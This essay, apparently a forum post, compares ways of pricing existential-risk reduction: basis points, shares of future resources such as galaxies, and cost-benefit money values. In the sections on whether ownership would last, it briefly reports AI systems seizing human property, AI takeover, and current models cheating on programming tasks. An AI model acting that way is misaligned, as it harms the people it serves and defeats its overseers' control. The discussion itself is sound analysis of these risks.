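The assumption of ten billion people for a million years may also be far too generous. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. With lives of 80 years, that is roughly 4,000 times fewer life-years than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. A projection that holds fertility constant for many centuries is also unreliable, but donors don't need to settle this dispute to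 compare two biosecurity projects in basis points.

### When a basis point beats malaria nets

In 2023, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities asked how cheaply a project would have to reduce existential risk to beat the best global health charities, counting only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. Duffy assumed that population and quality of life would stay near current levels or rise slightly. Duffy mainly compared such projects with the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets and, in the model, saves about 19 years of healthy life per $1,000.

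For a risk-neutral donor, who maximises expected value, a project is more than ten times as good as nets if it averts more than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, or costs less than about $667 million per basis point. A simple calculation roughly explains this threshold. Eight billion people over 150 years make 1.2 trillion life-years, and 1.5 basis points of that is 180 million. A project at the threshold therefore saves about 180 life-years per $1,000, a little under ten times as many as nets.

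The threshold depends on whose lives count. With 10^16 life-years at stake, a project would beat nets at least tenfold if it cost less than about $5 trillion per basis point. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme costs $125 billion per basis point on their highest estimate of the risk, so it would easily meet that standard, but it costs nearly 200 times too much by Duffy's. Neither comparison includes the ordinary pandemics that better health systems would prevent. Two donors can agree on how many basis points every project averts and still disagree about whether to fund existential risk work or malaria nets.

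Duffy also considered donors who dislike risk. Two of the twelve hypothetical $100 million projects in the model avert almost the same amount of risk on average, 1.6 and 1.5 basis points per $1 billion. Each has a 90% chance of changing the risk. If the first project changes the risk, there is a 90% chance that it reduces it. For the second, that chance is 55%, but the project averts twice as much risk when it succeeds. A risk-neutral donor would value them about equally, at 188 and 200 years of healthy life per $1,000.

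Duffy used two models of a donor who is slightly averse to wasting money or doing harm. The second project was worse than doing nothing in both. The first was still worth funding, but it was only about twice as good as nets in one model, and nets were about ten times better in the other. The first project kept most of its tenfold lead if the donor credited it with changing the odds of a catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened.

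Duffy writes that donors who particularly want to avoid the worst outcomes would favour existential risk work, but in the summary of results for a moderate version of this attitude, the first project is barely ahead of nets. Donors with any of these attitudes need to know how likely a project is to backfire, and they can't learn that from an average number of basis points.

### How background risk changes the value of a basis point

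Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)^2, and so on. Adding up these probabilities and multiplying by *v* gives the expected value of the future:

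*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a 20% risk per century, the expected number of future centuries is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which comes to 4, so the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. At a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Suppose a project lowers this century's risk by an absolute amount *d* and leaves later risks unchanged. If humanity survives because of the project, it gains this century's value plus the expected value of everything afterwards, which together equal *v*/*r*. The project is therefore worth *dv*/*r*. Reducing risk by one basis point is worth 0.0005 centuries, or about 18 days of civilisation, if the risk per century is 20%, and ten years if it is 0.1%.

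In this model, a higher existential risk makes each basis point of reduction less valuable, although people often argue that a high risk is a reason to spend more on reducing it. But a higher risk may also be easier to reduce. If the same effort always removes the same fraction of the risk, these two effects cancel out, and the project is equally valuable at any level of risk. Even then, removing all of this century's risk would be worth only as much as one extra century.

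Thorstad finds that the conclusion still holds under somewhat optimistic assumptions about progress. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, cutting a risk from 20% to 18% is worth half as much as the present century. If it grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century.

This affects comparisons with malaria nets more than comparisons between two projects that both lower this century's risk. If donors know the background risk, it multiplies the value of both projects by the same factor. If they don't, the problem from the two-world example recurs. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% per century. Project A averts 20 basis points if the risk is 20% and none if it is 0.1%, while project B averts 1 basis point either way. A averts ten times as many basis points on average. But A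 is worth one year of civilisation in the dangerous world and nothing in the safe one, an average of half a year. B is worth 18 days in the dangerous world and ten years in the safe one, an average of about five years, so it is about ten times as valuable as A.

A similar problem arises when projects last different lengths of time. Reducing this century's risk by some amount does not reduce cumulative risk by the same amount, as the earlier three-century example showed. Thorstad adds that people today have little control over cumulative risk. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, a single century at one in ten carries as much risk as that average allows over a hundred thousand centuries.

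Some projects could still have lasting effects, and Muñoz Morán extends the model to allow for this in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. The paper contrasts a law restricting computing power for AI, which might last five years before a new government repeals it, with a shield in space that might protect the Earth from asteroids for thousands of years.

Suppose an emergency measure halves the risk for this century only, and a new institution lowers it by 5% in every century from now on. The emergency measure averts ten times as many basis points this century. If the background risk is 20% per century, the emergency measure is also more valuable, because it is worth 0.5 centuries and the institution is worth 0.26. If the background risk is 0.1% per century, the emergency measure is still worth 0.5 centuries, but the institution is worth 53. Donors who disagree about background risk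 may therefore rank these projects differently, even if they agree about how much each reduces the risk this century.

### If the danger passes

The main reply to Thorstad is that risk is high now but will soon fall for good. Carl Sagan, and later Ord, suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which it has dangerous technology but hasn't yet learned to manage it.

Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth in that case, assuming a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, the cut is worth 160 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20% forever. If the period lasts 20 centuries, the cut is worth 3 centuries, and if it lasts 50, the advantage almost disappears. The later risk matters just as much. If the period lasts two centuries but the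 risk then falls only to 1%, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries.

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. If new technology is why risk is high today, more powerful technology could raise it further. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more precisely that richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad considers this the best argument of its kind, but objects that the largest risks come from technology rather than consumption and that countries tend to leave the cost of global safety to others. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 for the next century.

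These are good reasons to doubt any particular story about how the danger will end. But Thorstad leaves aside the important possibility that advanced AI might end it, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body that can manage the risks. Even a small chance of a short dangerous period has a large effect on expected value. Suppose a donor gives a 1% chance to the two-century period followed by a 0.01% risk, and otherwise expects a 20% risk for ever. The one-tenth cut is then worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as under constant risk. Someone who distrusts small probabilities of enormous benefits won't find this persuasive, but an expected-value maximiser would have to be more than 99% confident that Thorstad is right before ignoring this chance.

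*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* goes further and argues that a lower near-term risk is practically no evidence about the expected value of the far future. This is hard to accept if the danger does pass, because surviving the next two centuries would then be most of what a long future requires.

### Extinction and smaller catastrophes

A count of basis points leaves out any catastrophe that isn't existential, however many people it kills. The usual defence comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than that between the first and second, because extinction also prevents all future generations. The defence assumes that survivors of the lesser catastrophe would have a good chance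 of rebuilding.

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, examine whether the population would recover. They use the model of diminishing returns from the first section and assume that governments care mainly about people alive now. These governments divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each danger does the same amount of good.

To such governments, averting a basis point of risk of a war that kills half of humanity is worth half as much as averting a basis point of extinction risk. They therefore stop funding work against the war when another $1 million would still avert, say, 2 basis points, but keep funding work against extinction until another $1 million would avert only 1. If the population would stay at half its former level forever, 2 basis points of the war do as much long-run damage as 1 basis point of extinction, so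 a donor who cares about all generations has no reason to prefer adding money to either cause. If the population would soon recover, the war does little long-run damage, and the donor should fund work against extinction.

Alexandrie and Eden summarise this in a long-term value ratio, which is the percentage of all present and future lives lost in a catastrophe divided by the percentage of present lives lost. The ratio is 1 for extinction, so in this model a smaller catastrophe with a ratio above 1 is a better target for the next dollar than extinction.

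Whether the population recovers depends on what determines how many children people have. In Malthusian models, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until the population returns to its old level, so the ratio is below 1. But economists generally consider this a poor description of modern societies, where fertility has fallen as incomes have risen. If social norms determine family size instead, a population that falls by half stays at half, and the ratio is 1.

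In the standard economic model of modern fertility, by Gary Becker and Robert Barro, a catastrophe that leaves factories and farmland intact makes labour scarce and raises wages. Higher wages make children more affordable, but parents also lose more income when they take time off work to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's calculations, the population partly recovers if the initial loss is below about 13%. Above that, the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the initial one, and the ratio of the two is highest for catastrophes that kill about 35% of people. They caution that this shows only that a ratio above 1 is possible. They are more confident about a nuclear war that destroys half of the world's capital along with half of its people. Wages would then stay the same, so the survivors would have no economic reason to change the size of their families, and the ratio would be 1.

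The same reasoning can produce very large figures. Alexandrie and Eden imagine saving a life with bed nets for $5,000 and adding $40,000 of capital so that wages don't fall. If the population stayed larger by the same proportion throughout a future with 10^24 expected lives, $100 spent this way would add about 275 billion lives, roughly a thousand times more than a published estimate for $100 spent on biosecurity. They don't take the number literally, and it holds only if people's decisions about having children follow the same model indefinitely.

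Alexandrie and Eden's comparison also assumes that governments already spend sensibly on behalf of people alive now. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suspect that governments have neglected unlikely but very large risks. If so, another $1 million may avert much more extinction risk than Alexandrie and Eden's model implies, and preventing extinction could be the better target even when the ratios are equal. But a donor who counts only basis points of extinction risk would give no credit for preventing the war, which is clearly wrong if the war would halve the future population.

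### Equal reductions, unequal futures

The unit's main limitation is that it doesn't measure how good the future is if no catastrophe comes. Suppose existential risk is 10%, and a vaccine programme and a worldwide surveillance system would each reduce it by 10 basis points. The vaccines have no other lasting effect, but the surveillance makes every surviving future 1% worse. Each project gains 0.1% of the value of a good future by making survival more likely. The surveillance system also loses 1% of that value in the roughly 90% of cases in which humanity survives, an expected loss of about 0.9%. The two projects are therefore equal in basis points, even though the surveillance system does about nine times as much harm as good.

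## Future resources as the unit

The vaccine programme and the surveillance system avert the same amount of risk but lead to different futures. A donor can measure the difference by estimating how much of the matter and energy within civilisation's reach is put to good use in each future. A scope-sensitive altruist, who thinks twice as much good is twice as valuable, would naturally count this quantity, since nearly all of these resources lie far outside the solar system.

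Very different outcomes can be compared by the share of future resources that goes to good use. Extinction leaves the reachable universe unused, so the share is zero. If an AI takes control and fills the universe with something worthless, the share is also about zero. If a few people seize power permanently, some of the resources may still do good. Ordinary ownership fits on the same scale, because someone who buys a galaxy and uses it well has secured one galaxy's resources for good use.

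Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of future resources would go to good use if nothing goes wrong, but only a tenth would after a seizure of power. Averting a basis point of either extinction risk or AI takeover risk then secures 0.01% of a half, or 50 millionths of all future resources. Averting a basis point of the risk of a seizure of power secures 40 millionths, because a tenth of the resources would have gone to good use anyway. Buying 40 millionths of the universe's resources from an owner who would have wasted them, and using them well, does as much good as averting a basis point of the risk of a seizure of power.

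Basis points can't measure what the buyer achieves, and they measure the seizure of power only if it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's totalitarian regime, for instance, is hard to classify. A donor who measures value in future resources doesn't have to classify it. If the regime has a 30% chance of collapsing, and half of the resources would then go to good use, the expected share put to good use is 22%.

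Basis points of existential risk would be an adequate unit if every likely future were either extremely good or almost worthless, because only the probability of getting a good one would matter. One argument for this is that any surviving society may converge on something close to the best possible society. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers this and other arguments for such a sharp division and finds them all inadequate.

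### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

The case for valuing the future by its resources goes back to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom starts from the fact that stars are already burning and nobody is using their energy, then estimates how many lives that energy could have supported.

Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10^13 stars. With technology that engineers have at least outlined, one star could power about 10^42 computer operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. The supercluster could support about 10^38 minds at once. At roughly a century per life, each century of delay in settling it means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer every second. For readers who doubt that a computer could contain people, Bostrom also calculated the loss assuming ten billion biological humans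 around each star. It is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though they seem to favour speed. He reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could only speed up or delay expansion by years or decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The simplest way to reach this figure is to assume that civilisation would use the resources at a steady rate for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years would then lose 1% of them, which equals the expected loss from one percentage point of existential risk.

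On the same assumption, losing a millionth of future resources is as bad as a thousand-year delay. A project that brings expansion forward by a decade secures one hundred-millionth of future resources, so 10,000 such projects would do as much good as averting one basis point of existential risk. Bostrom therefore advised utilitarians to minimise existential risk. He thought this would hold even for people who discount the future somewhat, or who value things like friendship and beauty as well as happiness, as long as a significant part of what they value keeps increasing as the population grows.

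If only people alive now count, and none of them will live to see other galaxies, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom considered that loss similar in scale to the harm from poverty and disease. But he also thought it overconfident to give less than a 1% chance to medical advances that would keep some of them alive long enough. Those people would have an enormous amount to gain, but only if the technology arrived before they died, so a donor who cares only about people alive now has to balance safety against speed.

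Later writers mostly use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for a different loss. According to an Effective Altruism Forum reference entry of the same name, Bostrom meant resources that humanity reaches late, while Carl Shulman, Gwern Branwen and others apply the phrase to resources that humanity never reaches. A share of future resources can measure either loss.

### What a galaxy might cost

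Bostrom didn't put a price on future resources. In 2026 Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, estimated how much someone would have to invest today to afford a galaxy if galaxies are ever auctioned.

The reachable universe contains about 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way, so Kwa treated it as 20 billion galaxies of that size. In early 2026 the world had about $500 trillion in assets, of which about $260 trillion was investable. Buyers can't pay more in total than they own, so the most they could pay is an average of $25,000 per galaxy, or $13,000 counting only investable assets.

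A distant galaxy can be priced in today's dollars because the calculation depends only on relative wealth. If the world becomes a million times richer before the auction and an investor's portfolio grows just as fast, the investor still owns the same fraction of the world's wealth and can bid for the same fraction of the galaxies. Average wealth is about $60,000 per person, so an average person who invested all of it and kept pace with the world's growth could buy two or three galaxies.

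Kwa expected the actual price to be lower because people would value distant galaxies differently, and those who wanted them less would leave them cheaper for everyone else. Some would care as much about a galaxy 10 billion light-years away as about one 5 million light-years away. Others would pay more for the nearer one, and people who live traditional lives on Earth may not want either.

Kwa set the lower limit at about 1% of the world's assets for all the galaxies, or $250 per galaxy. If they sold for less, Kwa thought, whoever was in power a thousand years later would declare the auction unfair and reverse the sales, or shoot down the owners' space probes. The whole range was Kwa's weakly held guess.

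A millionth of the reachable universe is 20,000 galaxies, which would cost between $5 million (at $250 per galaxy) and $500 million (at $25,000 per galaxy). Kwa's reason for the lower limit suggests that the low price is a worse deal than it appears. If a millionth costs $5 million but a later government has a 90% chance of cancelling the sale, the buyer pays $50 million for each millionth they can expect to keep.

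### Buying a share as a benchmark

A commenter replying to Kwa independently estimated that about $20 million, invested well now, would buy a millionth of future resources, at $1,000 per galaxy. The commenter didn't recommend saving up for galaxies, because some donations would do 100 times as much good for a scope-sensitive altruist. If that is right, those donations can secure a millionth of future resources for $200,000, or a hundredth of a percent for $20 million.

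| | One millionth | A hundredth of a percent |
|---|---|---|
| Buying, Kwa's lowest price | $5 million | $500 million |
| Buying, the reply's price | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Buying, Kwa's highest price | $500 million | $50 billion |
| Donating, at 100 times the reply's rate | $200,000 | $20 million |

Averting a basis point of existential risk secures a hundredth of a percent of future resources only if a catastrophe would mean losing all of those resources and humanity would put all of them to good use if it survived. If humanity would put only half to good use, averting a basis point secures half as much and is worth $10 million at the donation rate.

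Buying a share is a useful benchmark even if nobody plans to do it. A donor with $20 million could invest the money and leave instructions to buy a millionth of the universe. A project that costs the same but secures less than a millionth is a worse use of the money. By the same measure, a law that secures three millionths does as much good as investing $60 million.

A grantmaker's bar is the minimum a project has to achieve per dollar. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) advises grantmakers to spend their time finding projects far above the bar. Moving $1 million from a project at the bar to one that is 10 times as good creates $9 million of value, while moving it to one that is 1.5 times as good creates only $500,000. If investing is the bar, $1 million has to secure at least 0.05 millionths of future resources, and a project 100 times as good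 secures 5 millionths.

The bar for a grant should usually be higher than beating investing. If a donor already knows of projects that secure a millionth for $200,000 and still need money, a project that costs $2 million for the same gain is ten times better than investing but ten times worse than those projects. The comparison with investing can therefore only rule projects out. Stein-Perlman adds that the bar depends on the donor, since donors who are open to unusual projects often have better options for their next dollar than donors with many restrictions.

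Even as a minimum, the benchmark is hard to meet. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity programme costs at least $125 billion for each basis point by which it reduces extinction risk, and each basis point secures at most 0.01% of future resources. Buying that share would cost $2 billion on the reply's figure and $50 billion on Kwa's highest. Judged only by its effect on extinction, the programme secures less per dollar than an investment account, unless ownership is very unlikely to last.

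The hundredfold advantage of donating is much less well supported than the price of a galaxy. The commenter gave no calculation for it, and $200,000 per millionth, or $20 million per basis point, would be more than fifty times cheaper than the lowest annual cost in AI Impacts' estimates, $1.1 billion. The best project available to a well-informed donor could plausibly be that much better than a typical one. But the figure is one person's judgement, and other donors would need to check it against projects they know before adopting it as their bar.

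Donors can also invest now and give later. According to Manifund, a charitable funding platform, the philosopher Will MacAskill has argued that large donors should keep their money in stocks until the intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems would rapidly improve AI. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* replies that other donors' money will grow even faster. Many future donors have their wealth in companies like Anthropic and OpenAI and have promised to give it away, but can't easily sell their shares yet.

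The reply uses a simple model in which a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic funding. Suppose a donor has $1 billion this year and everyone else gives $1 billion. If the donor waits while their money grows tenfold and everyone else's giving grows a hundredfold, the donor's share falls from half to about 9%. The donor's money may still have kept up with the world's total wealth. In that case, the donor could buy as many galaxies as before but would have much less influence over what charities do.

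### Whether ownership would last

All these prices assume that whoever controls the galaxies will respect claims that began as shares in today's companies. If the chance of this is *p*, a millionth costs $20 million divided by *p* in expectation, so at 10% it costs $200 million. (The reply's figure may already allow for part of this risk, in which case dividing by the whole of *p* counts that part twice.)

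Lermen argues in *On owning galaxies* that *p* is very low. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they last only as long as somebody powerful enforces them. The Aztecs had enormous wealth, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. An AI far more powerful than any government could likewise take shareholders' property, or persuade them to sign it all away legally. If there were many such AIs, they might respect each other's property while ignoring human contracts, much as people ignore the trees that dogs mark as their territory.

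Lermen adds that a benevolent AI wouldn't preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took over. This would be bad for investors but not necessarily for altruists, who would achieve their aim without buying a share if the AI redistributed the galaxies and people used them well. Buying a share therefore helps only if ownership survives and other owners would have done less good with the resources.

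In the discussion under Lermen's post, the writer Scott Alexander defended this middle range as one possibility among several. He agreed that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. He also accepted that an AI aligned with the good of humanity might redistribute wealth, but said companies aren't trying to build one. They instruct their models, in written documents, to serve users, obey the law and defer to the company in certain ways, as a good remote worker would. Alexander thinks that if this approach still works for much more capable systems, present-day governments and companies could gradually develop into whatever comes next. Money might keep its value because rich people want it to, and because nobody would have time to replace the system.

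Some commenters found this too optimistic. One pointed out that current models still cheat on programming tasks, so they evidently haven't absorbed their instructions. Alexander had also argued that a chief executive couldn't secretly make an AI loyal to himself without the staff noticing. Another commenter asked whether the company as a whole could make an AI loyal to itself at everyone else's expense. That would be enough to ruin most investors, because someone who owns a thousandth of an AI company has almost no say in how it trains its models and may find that the company doesn't honor their shares.

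In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes letting AIs own property, so that they have something to lose if the legal system collapses. Even powerful AIs might then leave human property alone. Taking it may be easy, but once that becomes normal, everybody has to worry about being next. Assadi extends the argument in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), claiming that AIs that rely on a shared system of property wouldn't steal from or kill humans, because doing so would undermine that system.

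This is a reasonable answer to Lermen if AIs expect newer systems to overtake them, since they would then want protection for owners who are no longer useful. The answer is weaker if AIs can reliably tell human owners from AI owners, because they could then take from the humans and reassure the AIs, as Lermen's comparison with dogs suggests.

Assadi's proposal also looks different when measured in resources rather than basis points. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humans have a 60% chance of keeping all future resources if AIs have no property rights, and a 70% chance of keeping 90% of them if AIs do. Granting the rights lowers the risk of losing everything by 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points. But if only human-owned resources are put to good use, the expected share put to good use rises only from 60% to 63%. If AIs would also use their 10% well, it rises to 70%.

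This dispute seems to show that nobody should count on ownership lasting, but a benchmark can still be calculated from the probability *p* that it will. Even if *p* is 10%, buying a basis point (0.01%) of future resources would cost $20 billion, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme would still cost six times as much per basis point. The programme is cheaper than buying only if *p* is below 1.6%. At 10%, a donation that secures a millionth for $200,000 would be 1,000 times better than buying, compared with 100 times if ownership were certain to last. Lermen's argument therefore makes donating look better, provided that someone estimated the donation's effect directly rather than from the price of galaxies.

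If *p* is zero, no amount of money buys anything and the benchmark doesn't rule anything out. Since *p* may be high in some worlds and near zero in others, donors should average the shares their money secures across worlds before converting to dollars, for the reasons given in the two-world example.

### Keeping up with growth

An investor can also lose ground without anybody taking anything. If a portfolio grows by *r* a year and the world's wealth by *g*, then after *T* years the investor's share of the world's wealth has changed by a factor of

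((1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*))^*T*

Suppose the world's wealth grows by 6% a year and the portfolio by 5%. After a century, the investor has 39% of the original share, so someone who wants to end with a millionth has to start with about $52 million instead of $20 million. After 500 years, the investor has less than 1% of the original share and would have needed to start with $2.3 billion. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* also discusses investors who earn more than the growth rate of the economy and so control a growing share of the world's resources. If the portfolio grew by 7% a year, $7.8 million would be enough to end the century with a millionth.

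Critics of Kwa's estimate think that falling behind is much more likely. One argued that nobody can hold wealth passively over very long periods, because somebody has to manage it and it tends to end up with the managers or with revolutionaries. New companies also keep appearing, so a stake in the companies of 2026 shrinks as a share of the total. This dilution might stop mattering once the galaxies have been divided up, so the investor's final share depends heavily on how soon that happens. Rapid growth from AI could make it happen sooner, but could also widen the gap between the portfolio's growth and the world's. If the world's wealth doubles every year and a portfolio grows by only 50%, the investor loses 94% of their share in ten years.

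A related objection is that owners of capital may lose their bargaining power. Investors earn returns today because production can't happen without their factories and equipment. If a machine could build almost anything from raw materials, including copies of itself, today's factories might not be worth much. One reply is that control of matter and energy would still bring military power, so whoever had more of them could defend their share, at least if the economy doubled every six months rather than every two weeks. This is plausible for a group that physically controls mines and power plants, but a charity with an index fund would still depend on somebody else to enforce its claim.

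### Distant galaxies

Kwa's price treats all 20 billion galaxies alike, but many of them are only barely within reach. The universe is expanding, and by the time a probe arrived at one of these, it could no longer get back to Earth. If part of a galaxy's value comes from exchanging ideas with the rest of civilisation, these galaxies are worth less and the nearer ones cost more. (Someone asked Kwa why this contact would matter if a distant civilisation could simulate the others, and Kwa was unsure.)

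The price per galaxy can change a lot without affecting the price of a share. Suppose only a tenth of the galaxies, or 2 billion, have value. If buyers spend the same total amount as before, each of these galaxies costs ten times as much. But a millionth of everything valuable is now 2,000 galaxies instead of 20,000, so it costs the same. Kwa's maximum of $500 million still applies, because it is a millionth of the world's assets.

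The price of a share does change if the donor values distant galaxies differently from the market. Suppose near galaxies sell for $5,000 each and the distant nine-tenths for $250 each. A donor who values only the near ones pays $10 million for a millionth of what matters to them, while a donor who values all galaxies equally can get the same share for $5 million by buying distant ones. Scope-sensitive altruists would probably be like the second donor, since they care more about distant places than most people do.

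Distant galaxies may also be cheap because nobody can protect them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that a government on Earth enforces property rights by punishing people who violate them. This may not work between galaxies, because if an aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years. Forethought proposes sending superintelligent surveillance with every probe. Without something like that, owners would have to defend themselves, and if defence used up half of a galaxy's resources, a millionth that the owner could use would cost twice as much.

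## Money as the unit

Treasuries and foundations have budgets in money, and even a donor who measures benefits in future resources has to decide how many dollars each project gets. Measuring benefits in money too makes the decision simple, because a project is worth funding when its benefit exceeds its cost.

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to make decisions. According to Shulman and Thornley, executive orders since the Reagan administration have required American agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down regulations when agencies took too little notice of the results. An official who argues for pandemic defences on cost-benefit grounds is only asking the government to apply its usual rule to a new danger.

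An estimate in money can also include benefits unrelated to existential risk. Better defences against engineered pathogens would prevent some ordinary pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If the chance of a pandemic that bad is 1% a year, lowering it to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures they recommend would cost. A count of basis points leaves out these benefits, but an official working in money can add them to the value of a lower existential risk and compare the total with a new hospital or a tax cut.

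Brekke's objection that money gives extra weight to the people who value it least still applies. A simpler problem is that people often mean different things when they call something "worth $1 million".

### What "worth $1 million" can mean

Bergman (2022), in *What does ‘one dollar of value’ mean?*, lists about a dozen things that effective altruists might mean by calling an activity "worth $10,000". They might mean that an altruist in control of the whole world economy should pay that much for it, that a particular foundation should, or that they would pay it themselves. They might mean that the activity does as much good as spending $10,000 on preventing malaria deaths, which would save two lives at $5,000 each. Or they might just mean that the activity is good. Bergman advises people to say which meaning they intend.

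For existential risk, NunoSempere narrows the list to three meanings, which give very different values for the same one-basis-point reduction in risk. With eight billion people alive, averting one basis point of extinction risk saves 800,000 lives in expectation.

A dollar value can mean what society would pay. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and at that rate 800,000 lives are worth $8 trillion.

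A value in money can also mean the amount that would do as much good at a donor's other charities. If bed nets could save a life for $5,000 at any scale, saving 800,000 people with them would cost $4 billion.

Or it can mean the marginal price, which is what the best remaining opportunity charges for one more basis point. If a donor knows of a project that averts a basis point for $50 million and still needs money, then another basis point is worth $50 million to that donor, however much the lives are worth. (NunoSempere calls this "willingness to pay", a phrase that economists use for the most somebody would give up.)

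A basis point can therefore be worth $8 trillion, $4 billion or $50 million to people who agree about the risk and the number of lives at stake. A government deciding how much to tax its citizens needs to know how much they would pay to reduce the risk. A donor choosing between malaria nets and existential risk needs to know how the two compare, and a donor who has already chosen existential risk needs to know the marginal price of reducing it.

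A donor who judges projects by what a basis point is worth, rather than by the price at which other projects can avert one, can waste a lot of money. Suppose a donor has $1 billion and good projects are available at $50 million per basis point, so the donor could avert 20 basis points. If the donor instead approves anything under $4 billion per basis point, because that is what a basis point is worth in malaria nets, the whole budget might go to a project that averts only half a basis point. The donor would even think it a bargain, since $1 billion bought $2 billion of benefit. This is the same mistake as in NunoSempere's headphones example.

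### What society would pay

The $10 million figure comes mostly from wages. Suppose workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying for an extra $1,000 in pay. Ten thousand of these workers receive $10 million between them, and on average one dies from the added risk. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this value to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). That is more than the average person could pay out of one year's income, but it buys protection for decades of remaining life. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the cost over those years by paying 5% to 10% of their income annually. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during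 the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

The $100,000 is for removing the whole risk, and spending might remove only a little of it. Jones therefore builds a model in which people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on safety. With spending *x*, the risk is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−*ax*)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and *a* is how effective the money is. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and half of it is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.

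Counting only people alive today, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the figure rises to 29.5%. Since the inputs are uncertain, he ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

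These percentages seem far too high for the assumptions behind them, at least in the March 2025 version. Because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives, Jones values a life in the main case at about 120 years of average consumption. Eliminating the half of the risk that can be removed is then worth 0.5% of 120, or 0.6 years of GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, more than twice what the reduction is worth.

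The model appears to count the benefits of all ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If we count the full cost, spending a year's GDP removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth only 0.3 years of GDP. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, returns about 42 cents, so the right amount to spend in the main case would be zero.

The simpler argument about the $100,000 still holds because it doesn't use the model. At $10 million per life, averting one basis point of risk is worth $1,000 to each American, or $330 billion across all 330 million, so a sufficiently effective programme would still be worth its cost. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years is worthwhile if it averts more than about 8 basis points, but on the main assumptions it would avert about 3. The case for spending that much therefore depends on money reducing risk more effectively than Jones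 assumes.

Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic about what money can do. They estimate that a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion. Nearly $300 billion would go to pandemic defences, including a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, and up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. They expect the programme to lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 10 basis points. In the main case of Jones's model, the same money would lower AI risk by about half a basis point.

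They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the range used by the Department of Transportation, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

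Most of these assumptions are cautious. With a higher value of life, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The weak point is the assumed effect on risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. On the cautious figures, the programme would fail the cost-benefit test if it prevented a catastrophe in fewer than about 1 in 1,600.

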